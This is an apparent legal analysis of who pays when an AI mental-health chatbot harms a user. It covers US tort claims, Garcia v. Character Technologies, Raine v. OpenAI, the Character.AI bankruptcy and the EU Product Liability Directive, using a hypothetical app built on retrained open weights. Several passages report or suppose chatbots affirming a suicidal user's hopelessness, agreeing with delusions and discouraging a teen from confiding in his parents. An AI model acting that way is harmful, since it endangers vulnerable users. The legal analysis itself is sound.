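Regulators can fine an app maker or order it to change its product, but they rarely compensate the people it harmed. To get compensation, a harmed user usually has to bring a tort claim, which is a civil suit for a wrongful injury and mostly falls under state law. The user's strongest claim is against the app maker. The user can also sue the company behind the model. One federal judge has let such a claim proceed, but that company had allegedly done much more than publish its technology. No US court appears to have ruled on a claim against a developer that only published weights.

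### What a claimant must prove

Suppose a Fernlight subscriber with depression hints at suicidal thoughts. The keyword list misses the hint, and the model generates a warm reply affirming that her situation is hopeless. She later attempts suicide and survives with lasting injuries. She has three main claims against the founders.

| Claim | What she must prove | Her likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
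| Negligence | The founders owed her a duty of care, acted less carefully than a reasonable company would, and so caused her injury | They never tested the retrained model on people in crisis |
| Design defect | The design was unreasonably dangerous, which in many states means that a safer, practical design existed | Free classifiers detect far more suicidal messages than a keyword list |
| Failure to warn | The founders knew or should have known of a danger and gave no adequate warning, and a warning would have prevented the injury | The listing never mentions that the app can miss a crisis |

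Design defect and failure to warn are product liability claims. Under strict liability, the user would have to show that the product was defective, but not that the founders were careless. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because asking whether a safer design was practical is close to asking whether the founders acted reasonably.

Her failure-to-warn claim may be the weakest. The terms of service disclose that Fernlight isn't therapy, but not that it may overlook a suicidal message. However, if she never read the terms, the founders will argue that a better warning would have changed nothing.

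### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most detailed ruling on these questions is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months of using Character.AI. He had talked mostly to characters from Game of Thrones, but also to a character described as a "licensed CBT therapist". His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

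The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. In May 2025 she dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others proceed. A judge deciding such a request assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim, so the ruling doesn't establish that anyone did anything wrong.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, and strict liability applies only to products. Courts usually refuse to treat words and ideas as products, which is why people who blamed video games for violence lost their cases. Conway separated the app's design from what its characters said. Garcia complained that the app didn't confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, couldn't exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product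 as far as the claims arose from defects like these. She cited a Florida case in which a trial court treated Lyft's app as a product after it allegedly distracted a driver who hit someone.

Fernlight's keyword list is clearly part of its design. The model's reply to the subscriber is harder to classify, because the founders chose to train the model to be warm and that choice is visible only in what it writes. Her lawyer would do better to base her claim on the training than on the reply.

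Conway also had to find that the defendants owed a duty of care. A company normally has no duty to prevent a suicide unless it has custody of the person, as a hospital might, and Garcia conceded that nobody had custody of her son. But in Florida, anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they can control the risk. Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to meet this test. Fernlight's founders would meet it too, since they can change or switch off their app at any time.

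In January 2026, before the case reached a jury, the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other judges don't have to follow it.

### Google as the maker of a component

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on the language model LaMDA at Google. According to Garcia's complaint, Google refused to release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and they left in 2021 to start their company. Google later supplied the company with cloud computing. In August 2024, Google licensed Character.AI's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders. McKim (2026), in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*, describes the deal as a unique way of "acquiring" a company.

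The maker of a part is liable for harm from a finished product in two situations: the part itself is defective and causes the harm, or the maker substantially participates in building the part into the product and the combination is defective.

Conway wrote that if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public, Garcia had failed to allege that Google supplied a component. She compared that situation to an earlier case against drug companies whose labels a generic manufacturer had copied. But Garcia also alleged that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google", that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without Google's cloud services. Together, these allegations were enough for the claim to proceed.

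The reasoning about cloud services is the weaker part. Renting out computers is very different from deciding how a chatbot behaves, and Conway cited a case in which a company that designed car seats with Saturn had not participated enough in the design of the car. An ordinary cloud host probably faces little legal risk unless it also supplies the model or helps build the app.

Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. To be liable for aiding and abetting, a defendant must actually know of the wrongdoing and substantially assist it. Google's employees had researched the dangers its models posed to users. Conway contrasted Google's customized cloud services with Twitter's platform, which was open to everyone. In 2023 the Supreme Court had refused to hold Twitter responsible for a terrorist attack merely because the Islamic State group used that platform.

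A Google spokesperson said the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether that was true.

### Free speech and Section 230

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case because users have a right to receive what a chatbot writes. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. In her view, the defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything.

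The free speech group FIRE, on its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls this analysis "cursory". The criticism has some merit, since people plainly read chatbots' replies for the ideas in them. But even if a higher court treats the replies as protected speech, some claims should survive, such as those over a missing age check, which expresses very little.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, is a separate defense that Conway didn't discuss. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider", a term that covers anyone who helps create or develop the information. A social network can therefore use Section 230 when a user posts something harmful, but a chatbot writes its own replies. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said it doesn't protect generative AI.

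Fernlight's API twin has a slightly better argument than Fernlight does. Its founders could say that the API provider, another company, generated the harmful text, though a court would probably reply that their system prompt helped shape it. Fernlight can't make this argument because it runs the model itself.

### Suicide and causation

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal chain between a defendant's conduct and the death. They made exceptions if the defendant had custody of the person, or had caused a mental state in which the person couldn't resist the impulse. Many courts now put more weight on whether the suicide was foreseeable. Fernlight's founders would find it hard to deny that suicide was foreseeable, because they wrote a list of keywords related to it.

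The subscriber will find it harder to prove that the app made a difference. She was already depressed, and the founders will say she would have attempted suicide anyway. The conversation logs are her best evidence, and Fernlight may hold the only copy. An API provider might have another, unless it has already deleted the logs.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16 that April, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in them. Their claims include negligence, design defect and failure to warn. In its November 2025 response, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had risk factors before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The parents can use the last point against OpenAI by arguing that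 a system that detected a crisis so often should have stopped the conversation. The case does not appear to have reached a verdict.

In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits in California over deaths and delusions. The next month, the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The case is unusual because Adams wasn't the ChatGPT user, so OpenAI can't argue that she misused it.

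State attorneys general are suing too. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and sometimes assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". States have an easier task than the Raines because they can usually win a consumer protection case without proving that a product caused a particular death. But penalties generally go to the state, so a harmed user may receive nothing even if the state wins.

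In all these cases, OpenAI both trained the model and ran the chatbot. The cases may settle whether a chatbot is a product, but not how to divide responsibility between Fernlight and Alibaba.

### A developer that only published weights

If the subscriber sued Alibaba over Qwen3, she would first need a court with power over a Chinese company. In *Asahi Metal v. Superior Court* (1987), the Supreme Court held that California courts could not hear a claim against the Japanese maker of a valve in a motorcycle tire, even though the company knew some of its valves ended up in the state. She wouldn't have this problem with Meta, which has its headquarters in California.

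Next, she would have to fit the weights into the component-parts doctrine. Alibaba has never heard of Fernlight and can't have participated in building the app, so she would have to show that the model itself was defective. Courts are reluctant to find a defect in a general-purpose material that is safe for many uses. In the 1980s Vitek, a small company, made jaw implants with Teflon from DuPont, which had warned that it didn't make the material for medical use. The implants broke down, Vitek went bankrupt, and injured patients sued DuPont. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont in 1996. Two years later Congress gave suppliers of implant materials further protection because it feared they would stop selling the materials.

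That history favors Alibaba, but the comparison is imperfect. DuPont didn't make Teflon for jaw implants, whereas developers train chat models to talk to people and know that some are in distress. Some faults are also present in the model before anyone builds an app with it. In Moore and colleagues' tests, even models with careful instructions responded badly to delusions. A claim about that fault would be stronger than one about a missed crisis, which a better detector in the app could have caught.

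Conway's remark about public technology doesn't settle the matter either, because she was discussing a company that had allegedly built its own model with similar technology. Fernlight runs a copy of Alibaba's file, which looks much more like a part.

Alibaba would then point out that the founders had retrained the model. Strict liability traditionally requires a product to reach the user without substantial change. Some states make an exception for changes that the manufacturer could foresee, and Alibaba publishes its weights partly so that others can retrain them. To test whether the retraining mattered, the subscriber's expert could run the same conversation many times through the original Qwen3 and through Fernlight's version. If both versions produced, at similar rates, replies agreeing that her situation was hopeless, the retraining probably wasn't the cause. If only Fernlight's version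 produced such replies, she would have a strong case against the founders and a weak one against Alibaba.

Harm is easy to foresee because so many people ask chatbots for mental health advice, but control is harder to prove. Alibaba can't change a copy that Fernlight has already downloaded, so a court using Florida's test might find that it had no duty. A better finding would be that Alibaba controlled the risk until it published the weights. Before then, it could have tested how the model responds to delusions, trained it further, and, at very little cost, warned app makers about any remaining faults. But the subscriber would also have to prove that Fernlight's four founders would have read the warning and acted on it.

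Strict liability covers businesses that distribute products commercially, and giving a product away to promote something else can count as commercial distribution. Alibaba sells cloud services, so a court might treat its free models as promotion for those services. Someone like ouchni, who uploads a model as a hobby, probably faces only a negligence claim.

Developers might also argue that weights are published information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled against two people who became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, because the ideas in a book aren't a product. But the judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because people use them as technical tools, and suggested that software might also be a product. Weights are closer to a chart than to an encyclopedia because nobody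 reads them for their ideas.

The disclaimer in Alibaba's license shouldn't block the subscriber's claim, but Fernlight's own terms might, since they may require her to take disputes to a private arbitrator. Because Garcia's son was a minor, she could renounce any contract he had made, but an adult subscriber generally can't renounce her own.

The best argument for holding the developer liable is that it can fix a fault once for every later app, while a small app maker may be unable to find the fault or pay for the harm. Developers who can't be sued also have less reason to look for such faults before release. The best argument against liability is that the developer can't choose who builds on its model, charge them for the risk or stop a careless app maker. If developers could be sued over any app's mistakes, some would stop publishing weights, including to careful projects like Therabot.

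Current law favors the model's developer. A narrow negligence claim would still make sense if the original weights had a serious fault that the developer knew about and concealed, or would have found with ordinary testing. Even then, the app maker should be responsible for its own retraining and guardrails.

### An API provider that sees the messages

The subscriber would have a better case against the API provider that supplies Fernlight's twin. An API provider handles every message and can close the account, so it can still control the risk on the day of the harm.

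But she would probably fail to show that it aided and abetted the twin's founders. Conway noted that carelessly overlooking a wrong doesn't count as knowing about it. A standard API that anyone can sign up for is also more like Twitter's platform than like the services Google customized for Character Technologies. A negligence claim is more promising. It would be powerful evidence if the provider's classifier had flagged her messages for weeks and nobody had acted.

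This discourages providers from checking for danger, because a provider that never checks creates less evidence against itself. Judges can reduce the problem by asking what a reasonable provider would have noticed, not only what the defendant noticed. They should also give providers credit for monitoring even if it sometimes fails, or lawyers will find it safest to recommend less monitoring.

### Clinicians and employers

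A therapist already owes patients a duty of care, so a patient whose therapist recommended Fernlight wouldn't need to argue about foreseeable risks to strangers. She would have to prove that a competent therapist wouldn't have recommended the app to her, or would have checked how she was using it. Recommending an untested stress app to someone with recent suicidal thoughts would be hard to defend. Therapists usually carry malpractice insurance, so a claim against one may be worth more than a claim against four founders with no money. In Illinois, her lawyer could also cite the state's limits on how licensed professionals use AI.

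Therapists may face claims even over apps they never recommended. According to Garcia's complaint, her son's therapist didn't know he used Character.AI and thought social media was causing his problems. As more patients talk to chatbots, failing to ask about them could become negligent.

An employer that only lists an app among its staff benefits faces much less legal risk. An employee would have a better claim if the employer had described the app as treatment, pressed her to use it, or ignored complaints about it. If her injury counts as work-related, state workers' compensation may be her only remedy against the employer. It doesn't require proof of fault, but it usually pays less than a successful lawsuit.

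### Bills that would divide liability

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let individuals and attorneys general sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. An app maker that substantially modified or deliberately misused a system would be liable like a developer. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, which would make it easier to sue Alibaba.

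Fernlight's founders retrained their model, so they could well count as having modified it. The bill would remove the argument over whether software is a product, but the subscriber would still have to prove that the original weights were defective before she could recover from Alibaba. She would need the side-by-side test of the two models to do that.

Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which faces the same January deadline as the GUARD Act. Durbin is retiring, so Hawley would need a new partner to reintroduce it.

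Another bill, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act from June 2025, would instead protect developers from many lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors use their AI, as long as the developers publish information about its design and limits. A patient harmed by such an error would have to seek compensation mainly from her therapist. The bill would not affect Fernlight's subscribers, who use the app without a professional.

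Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to everyone from Alibaba to Fernlight, but they can still raise their other defenses, including causation.

### When the app maker can't pay

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company partly blamed "potential litigation related liabilities", but in 2025 it also spent more on computing than it earned. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that 404 Media found in a declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams: computing cost $10 million a month in 2025, while monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million.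 Adams also wrote that the company had saved money by "post-training open-weight models" instead of developing its own.

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company. Someone with an injury claim joins the other unsecured creditors, who share whatever remains after secured lenders and the costs of the case are paid. If $10 million remained for $100 million of claims, a family with a $5 million claim would receive $500,000. State officials can usually continue cases to protect the public, but they can't simply collect a fine ahead of other creditors.

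The company then held an auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026). Disney bid $20 million for other assets, including a license to some of the company's intellectual property. That cash and Disney's bid total $44.7 million, which is less than the company's debts even before it pays its lawyers and bankers.

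The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8. The company is asking to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, people whom Character.AI has already harmed generally can't sue the new owner for that harm. Their claims attach to the money from the sale instead. The new owner would be responsible only for harm it causes.

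A coalition of attorneys general told the court in October that any sale must address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They also reserved the right to object later. The company has since said that it won't transfer the accounts or data of users under 18, which protects their privacy but doesn't compensate anyone.

Claimants can still turn to any insurance the company has and to defendants that aren't bankrupt. The pause on lawsuits doesn't normally protect a company like Google, which is why the component claim in *Garcia* was so valuable. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy plan can't release such defendants from claims unless the claimants consent. But a wealthy second defendant may not have to pay all the damages. In Florida, each defendant generally pays only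 for its own share of the fault, so if a jury put 80 percent of the blame on Character Technologies and 20 percent on Google, a family could collect only 20 percent of the damages from Google.

Someone harmed after Character.AI switched to open-weight models could be in a worse position than someone harmed before. Google allegedly helped to build the earlier technology, but the developer of a downloaded model may have done nothing except publish it. A Fernlight subscriber would have the same problem, and probably couldn't collect from an auction of Fernlight's assets either, because few bidders would pay much for a keyword list and a lightly retrained copy of a free model.

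## What can a harmed user claim under the EU's new product liability rules?

A harmed user in the EU will soon have a stronger claim against the app maker than a user in the United States has, and sometimes a claim against the model's developer too. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and requires its manufacturer to pay for injuries caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was careful. The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It is unsettled whether that exclusion protects a company like Alibaba, which gives away model weights and sells cloud services.

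### When the new rules apply

The Directive covers products that companies place on the EU market after December 8, 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date.

Member states have to write the Directive into national law by December 9, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Germany published its law on October 27, and Austria had a draft but no government bill by December 4. In Italy, a parliamentary committee was still hearing witnesses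 in September (Radio Radicale, *Commissione Giustizia della Camera*, 2026). Other countries may have finished since these sources were published.

In a country that misses the deadline, courts must interpret existing law to fit the Directive as far as they can, but they can't apply the Directive itself against a private company. An injured person may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

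A directive from 1985 still governs older products. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software, which it doesn't mention. If Fernlight was on sale before December 9, its founders could argue that only the old rules apply. They would lose that argument if they later changed the app substantially, because the new Directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. Alibaba could argue that Qwen3, which it released in April 2025, is an older product even inside a newer app.

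### Damage and defect

Suppose Fernlight and the model behind it are both released in 2027. A subscriber in Germany writes that her colleagues are secretly filming her at home. For several weeks, the model's replies agree with her and praise her for noticing. She stops going to work and later receives hospital treatment for psychosis.

Her illness counts as damage because the Directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to its recitals, a doctor must have certified the harm, and the harm must affect her general state of health. Loneliness or dependence on the app would not be enough without a diagnosis. She can claim medical costs, lost income and, if German law allows it, compensation for suffering. National law can't cap the total.

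A court would probably treat the replies that injured her as a software defect, though none has yet ruled on this under the new Directive. The founders might argue that words caused the injury and that information isn't a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had printed a harmful health tip. But Fernlight's software generated the replies, and the founders had trained it to be warm. The Directive's recitals describe software as "capable of causing damage through its execution", which fits a chatbot better than a newspaper.

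A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. This helps the harmed user a great deal, because the founders can foresee that people with serious mental illness will use a "stress support" app, however they describe it in the listing. Stating that Fernlight isn't therapy won't protect the founders either. Under the Directive's recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and the Directive doesn't let a company exclude its liability by contract.

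To prove that a supportive chatbot is defective, a harmed user would have to show that people can reasonably expect it not to encourage a delusion. The existence of a safer app isn't enough by itself.

### Evidence and presumptions

She must prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but the Directive makes this easier. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which could include Fernlight's training conversations, test results and logs. Courts can protect trade secrets and must keep the request proportionate. If the founders refuse to comply, the court presumes that the app was defective.

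The court also presumes a defect if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. If the founders had advertised Fernlight as a treatment for psychosis without a certificate, she could point to their breach of medical device law. As a wellness app, Fernlight is subject to few specific safety rules, so this presumption helps her less.

Causation is harder to prove, because many people develop psychosis without using a chatbot. If the user has proved the defect, the court presumes causation when the injury is typical of that defect. Under the recitals, courts should judge whether an injury is typical mainly from similar cases, but there are hardly any yet.

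She would more likely rely on a rule for technically complex cases. If proving causation would be excessively difficult, she only has to show that the defect is a likely cause. The recitals list machine learning as one source of such difficulty and don't require her to explain how the AI system works. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for this rule.

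The founders can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that her psychosis began before she subscribed. They can also ask the court to order her to disclose evidence, which might include her psychiatric records. The court must limit such an order to what is necessary, but the prospect of disclosing such records could still discourage people from suing.

The founders have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the founders themselves knew. Moore and colleagues reported in 2025 that models respond badly to delusions, so this defense would probably fail in 2027. Finland doesn't allow this defense.

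### Updates and control

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can't use that defense if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A company has control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else. Fernlight's founders can change their app at any time, so they remain responsible for its safety while people use it.

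An API provider also keeps control, because it runs the model that answers each message. Alibaba's position is less clear, because it can publish a safer version of Qwen3 but can't install it on Fernlight's servers. The recitals exclude liability for a missing security update if installing it is beyond the manufacturer's control, so Alibaba could argue that the founders were responsible for replacing the model. That wouldn't excuse a defect already in the weights when Alibaba released them.

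### The company behind the model

If a defective component makes an app defective, the user can sue both the app maker and the component's manufacturer. "Component" includes intangible items and digital services, so it could cover downloaded weights or a model that an app reaches through an API. Weights are a file of numbers, but the app uses them directly to compute its output, which makes them more like a finished program than "the mere source code of software", which the recitals exclude.

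The user can collect the full amount from either company. If a court awarded her €150,000 and found the founders mostly to blame, a large model developer might still have to pay all of it and then try to recover some from the founders. In Florida, a developer generally pays only its own share.

The model's developer has a defense if the defect came from the design of the finished app. Alibaba could argue that Fernlight's warmth training made the model agree with users' delusions. Comparing the original model with the retrained one would help settle this, as it would in an American case.

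Her lawyer might also argue that Alibaba authorized Fernlight's retraining and could be responsible for its effects. Under the Directive, a change is within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. Read literally, that covers Qwen3's license, which allows anyone to modify the model. A court should be reluctant to accept this argument, because allowing everyone to make changes is very different from approving one company's change. Accepting it would also make it safer for developers to ban modification than to allow it.

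Someone who substantially modifies another company's product and supplies it commercially also counts as a manufacturer. To be substantial, the change must increase or alter the risk and go beyond what the original developer's risk assessment foresaw, unless product safety law sets another test. The rule adds little to the duties of Fernlight's founders, who are already the manufacturers of their app. It matters more for a fine-tuner like Compumacy if it publishes a modified model as part of a business.

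### When is free software commercial?

The Directive exempts open-source software only if its developer or supplier isn't acting commercially. Uploading software to a public site doesn't normally count as placing it on the market, and under the recitals, non-profit organizations are presumed to act non-commercially. The exemption doesn't apply if the supplier charges for the software, or takes personal data for purposes other than improving its security, compatibility or interoperability.

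The recitals don't directly address a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its other services. Alibaba could point out that it charges nothing for Qwen3, requires no personal data from people who download it elsewhere, and publishes it on an open site. The user could answer that the Directive covers commercial supply "free of charge" and that the recitals mention products given away in a sponsoring campaign. The Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024) also recognizes that companies can supply open-source software commercially.

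The user has the better argument if she can show that the release was part of Alibaba's business strategy. Alibaba profits if developers who know Qwen3 later buy its cloud services. But a court could limit the rule to companies that earn money from the software more directly. The AI Act's separate open-source exemption wouldn't settle this, because it removes regulatory duties and doesn't deal with compensation.

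The recitals describe open-source licenses as allowing anyone to run, study, change and share the software. Because of its restrictions, Llama 3.1's license probably doesn't qualify as open source. A fully permissive license might not qualify either if "source code" includes the training data and training code, which few developers publish.

The exclusion covers only software that is both open-source and non-commercial, so a permissive license doesn't protect a commercial developer. A university that released weights under a research-only license might not qualify, but it still wouldn't be liable if it had no commercial purpose, because it would never have placed a product on the market.

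### The same injury with three different models

The user's claim against Fernlight's founders doesn't depend on where they got the model. The EU Directive's recitals say that a manufacturer who builds non-commercial software into a commercial app can be liable for defects in that software. The table shows whom she could sue under the Directive if the same injury happened with each of three different models.

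| Source of the model | Possible defendants | What she must show |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from a non-commercial group | The founders | The app was defective and caused her illness; it doesn't matter whether the fault began in the original weights |
| Free weights from a large company | The founders and probably the company | The same for the founders; for the company, also that it released the weights commercially and that a defect in them made the app defective |
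| A commercial API | The founders of Fernlight's API twin and the API provider | The same for the founders; for the provider, also that its model was defective and made the app defective |

In the first case, she may win but collect almost nothing, because the only defendants are four people with hardly any insurance. In the second, she could have a wealthy defendant, but she might first spend years arguing about what "commercial activity" means.

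She wouldn't have that argument with an API provider, which charges for access. Suing the provider could also give her access to its logs and safety tests, because the Directive's disclosure rules apply to defendants and leave requests to other companies to national law. She would still have to show that the model itself was defective, and the provider could blame the founders' system prompt.

### Finding someone in the EU

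Fernlight's founders are in the United States, and a German judgment against them could be expensive to enforce. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the user can also sue its importer or its authorized representative in the EU. If neither exists, she can sue a company that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching the product, but a downloaded app has no such company.

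She could then turn to the app store. If no liable company in the EU can be identified, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier in the distribution chain, within a month of her request. Naming the American founders wouldn't be enough. But an app store would argue that it is an online platform. Platforms are liable in this way only if an average consumer would think that the platform, or a trader under its control, provides the app. Listings normally name the developer, so the store has a good defense.

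Member states can choose whether to set up funds for people who can't collect from an insolvent company. Italy's government has drafted a decree that would let people harmed by AI sue the responsible company's insurer directly. The decree wouldn't require companies to buy insurance, according to NT+ Diritto's *Danni da intelligenza artificiale*, so it wouldn't help a Fernlight subscriber if the founders were uninsured.

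### Claims based on fault

The Directive leaves in place national claims that rest on something other than a product defect. The user could sue a therapist who carelessly recommended Fernlight, or the founders for breach of contract. She could also sue a non-commercial developer that carelessly released a dangerous model, though she would have to prove a duty of care, carelessness and causation without the Directive's presumptions. Harm from a privacy breach falls under data protection law.

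Fault-based claims against manufacturers are less certain because they often concern the same defect. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* says it is unsettled whether such claims can continue in Germany alongside the new rules.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume causation in some cases. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. This is a weak answer for an injured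 user, because the AI Act doesn't entitle her to compensation.

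## Should makers of open-weight apps carry heavier duties than API customers?

Liability law mostly decides who pays after an app has harmed someone, and the threat of a lawsuit means little to a company with almost no money, whichever kind of model it uses. Lawmakers can also decide in advance who must prevent the harm. They should hold every mental health app to the same safety standard, because a person in crisis faces the same danger from Fernlight as from an equivalent app built on an API. A company that hosts its own model will usually have to do more to meet that standard, since it has no API provider to share the work.

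### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Economists often recommend placing liability on the "least cost avoider", which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defines as the party that can prevent or reduce a harm most cheaply. If fixing a fault would cost Fernlight $1,000 and Alibaba $1 million, making Alibaba liable would waste money.

Cato applies the idea to securities law and argues that a broker using a general AI model is better placed than the model's developer to prevent violations, partly because the broker has a compliance team. But Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, thinks the AI's developer may well be the party that can prevent some bad financial and legal advice at the lowest cost.

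For mental health apps, the answer depends on the type of failure. Usually, the app maker can most easily prevent a missed crisis, and the model developer can most easily prevent the model from agreeing with users' delusions. If training the model to sound warmer made it agree more, the fine-tuner could have avoided the added harm simply by skipping that training.

The principle also assumes that somebody knows enough to act. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) describe an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company can't see who else is in its supply chain. A model's developer doesn't know how its customers will use the model, and the customers don't know how the developer built it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often nobody knows enough about both to assess the risks reliably.

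A better rule would give each company a duty for the part it controls. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity". Under that test, Alibaba and Fernlight could both have a duty to prevent the same death, and neither could avoid responsibility by showing that the other might have prevented it more cheaply.

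### Passing responsibility along

Companies rarely volunteer for these duties. Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but nearly always thought that preventing it was someone else's job.

One person who worked on general-purpose tools compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making machines whose customer had used the pipe for gun barrels. Another, who had built translation software from open-source parts, placed the final responsibility on the client who deployed it. An open-source developer said that "the whole point is you can't control that". These comments suggest that voluntary guidelines won't settle the question of responsibility, though they don't show who should be responsible.

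*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment. Each company can plausibly blame another, and poor records make it hard to find out where the failure occurred.

The same uncertainty came up at the FDA's November 2025 meeting on therapy chatbots. According to the FDA's minutes, a committee member, Clarkson, asked whether developers, the clinicians who use these devices, or patients would be responsible once the devices were on the market. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot project, replied that developers should bear the main responsibility when a tool directly causes harm, although misuse by others complicates this. He also cautioned against expecting perfection and compared the tools to self-driving cars, which people judge against human drivers.

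Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said that in practice deployers usually carry the liability rather than developers, because technology companies have nothing like the malpractice system that covers doctors. He wanted companies to estimate the risk with actuarial models and to use contracts in which one party agrees to cover another's losses.

Jacobson and Trister don't necessarily disagree, since Jacobson was describing what should happen and Trister what does happen. But neither answer settles whether Alibaba or Fernlight is responsible. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, Jacobson assigns accountability to both "the developers and deploying organizations". By "developers" he probably meant people like himself, not Meta, because his team built Therabot and, by his account, started from downloaded models.

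### One standard for every app

US and EU device law and most state chatbot laws already apply the same duties to an app whatever model it uses. The main argument for this is that users can't tell which kind of model an app uses and suffer the same harm either way. Equal duties also give app makers no legal reason to prefer one kind of model, and regulators don't need to find out which model an app runs on, which would often be difficult. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have done relatively little to document which organizations in AI supply chains depend on which.

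Even if open-weight apps and apps that use an API carry the same duties, their users can be unequally protected, because only the API apps have a model provider that could notice if the makers ignored the rules.

A uniform standard for apps that placed no duty on API providers would also let them do nothing when they could protect users. Cobbe and colleagues argue that API providers keep control of their technology after customers have built it into products, but disclaim responsibility for the results in their contracts. A provider that knows an app is endangering people should have to warn the app maker and, if nothing changes, cut off the app.

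Too heavy a duty could backfire, because API providers might ban mental health apps. *Liability and organizational choice* describes a long-standing concern that more liability leads companies to contract risky work out to nearly insolvent firms, although the paper finds that this can also raise costs for the company contracting it out. With mental health apps, the work could move to small firms without a contract, since they could download a free model and serve the same users.

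### Extra duties for self-hosters

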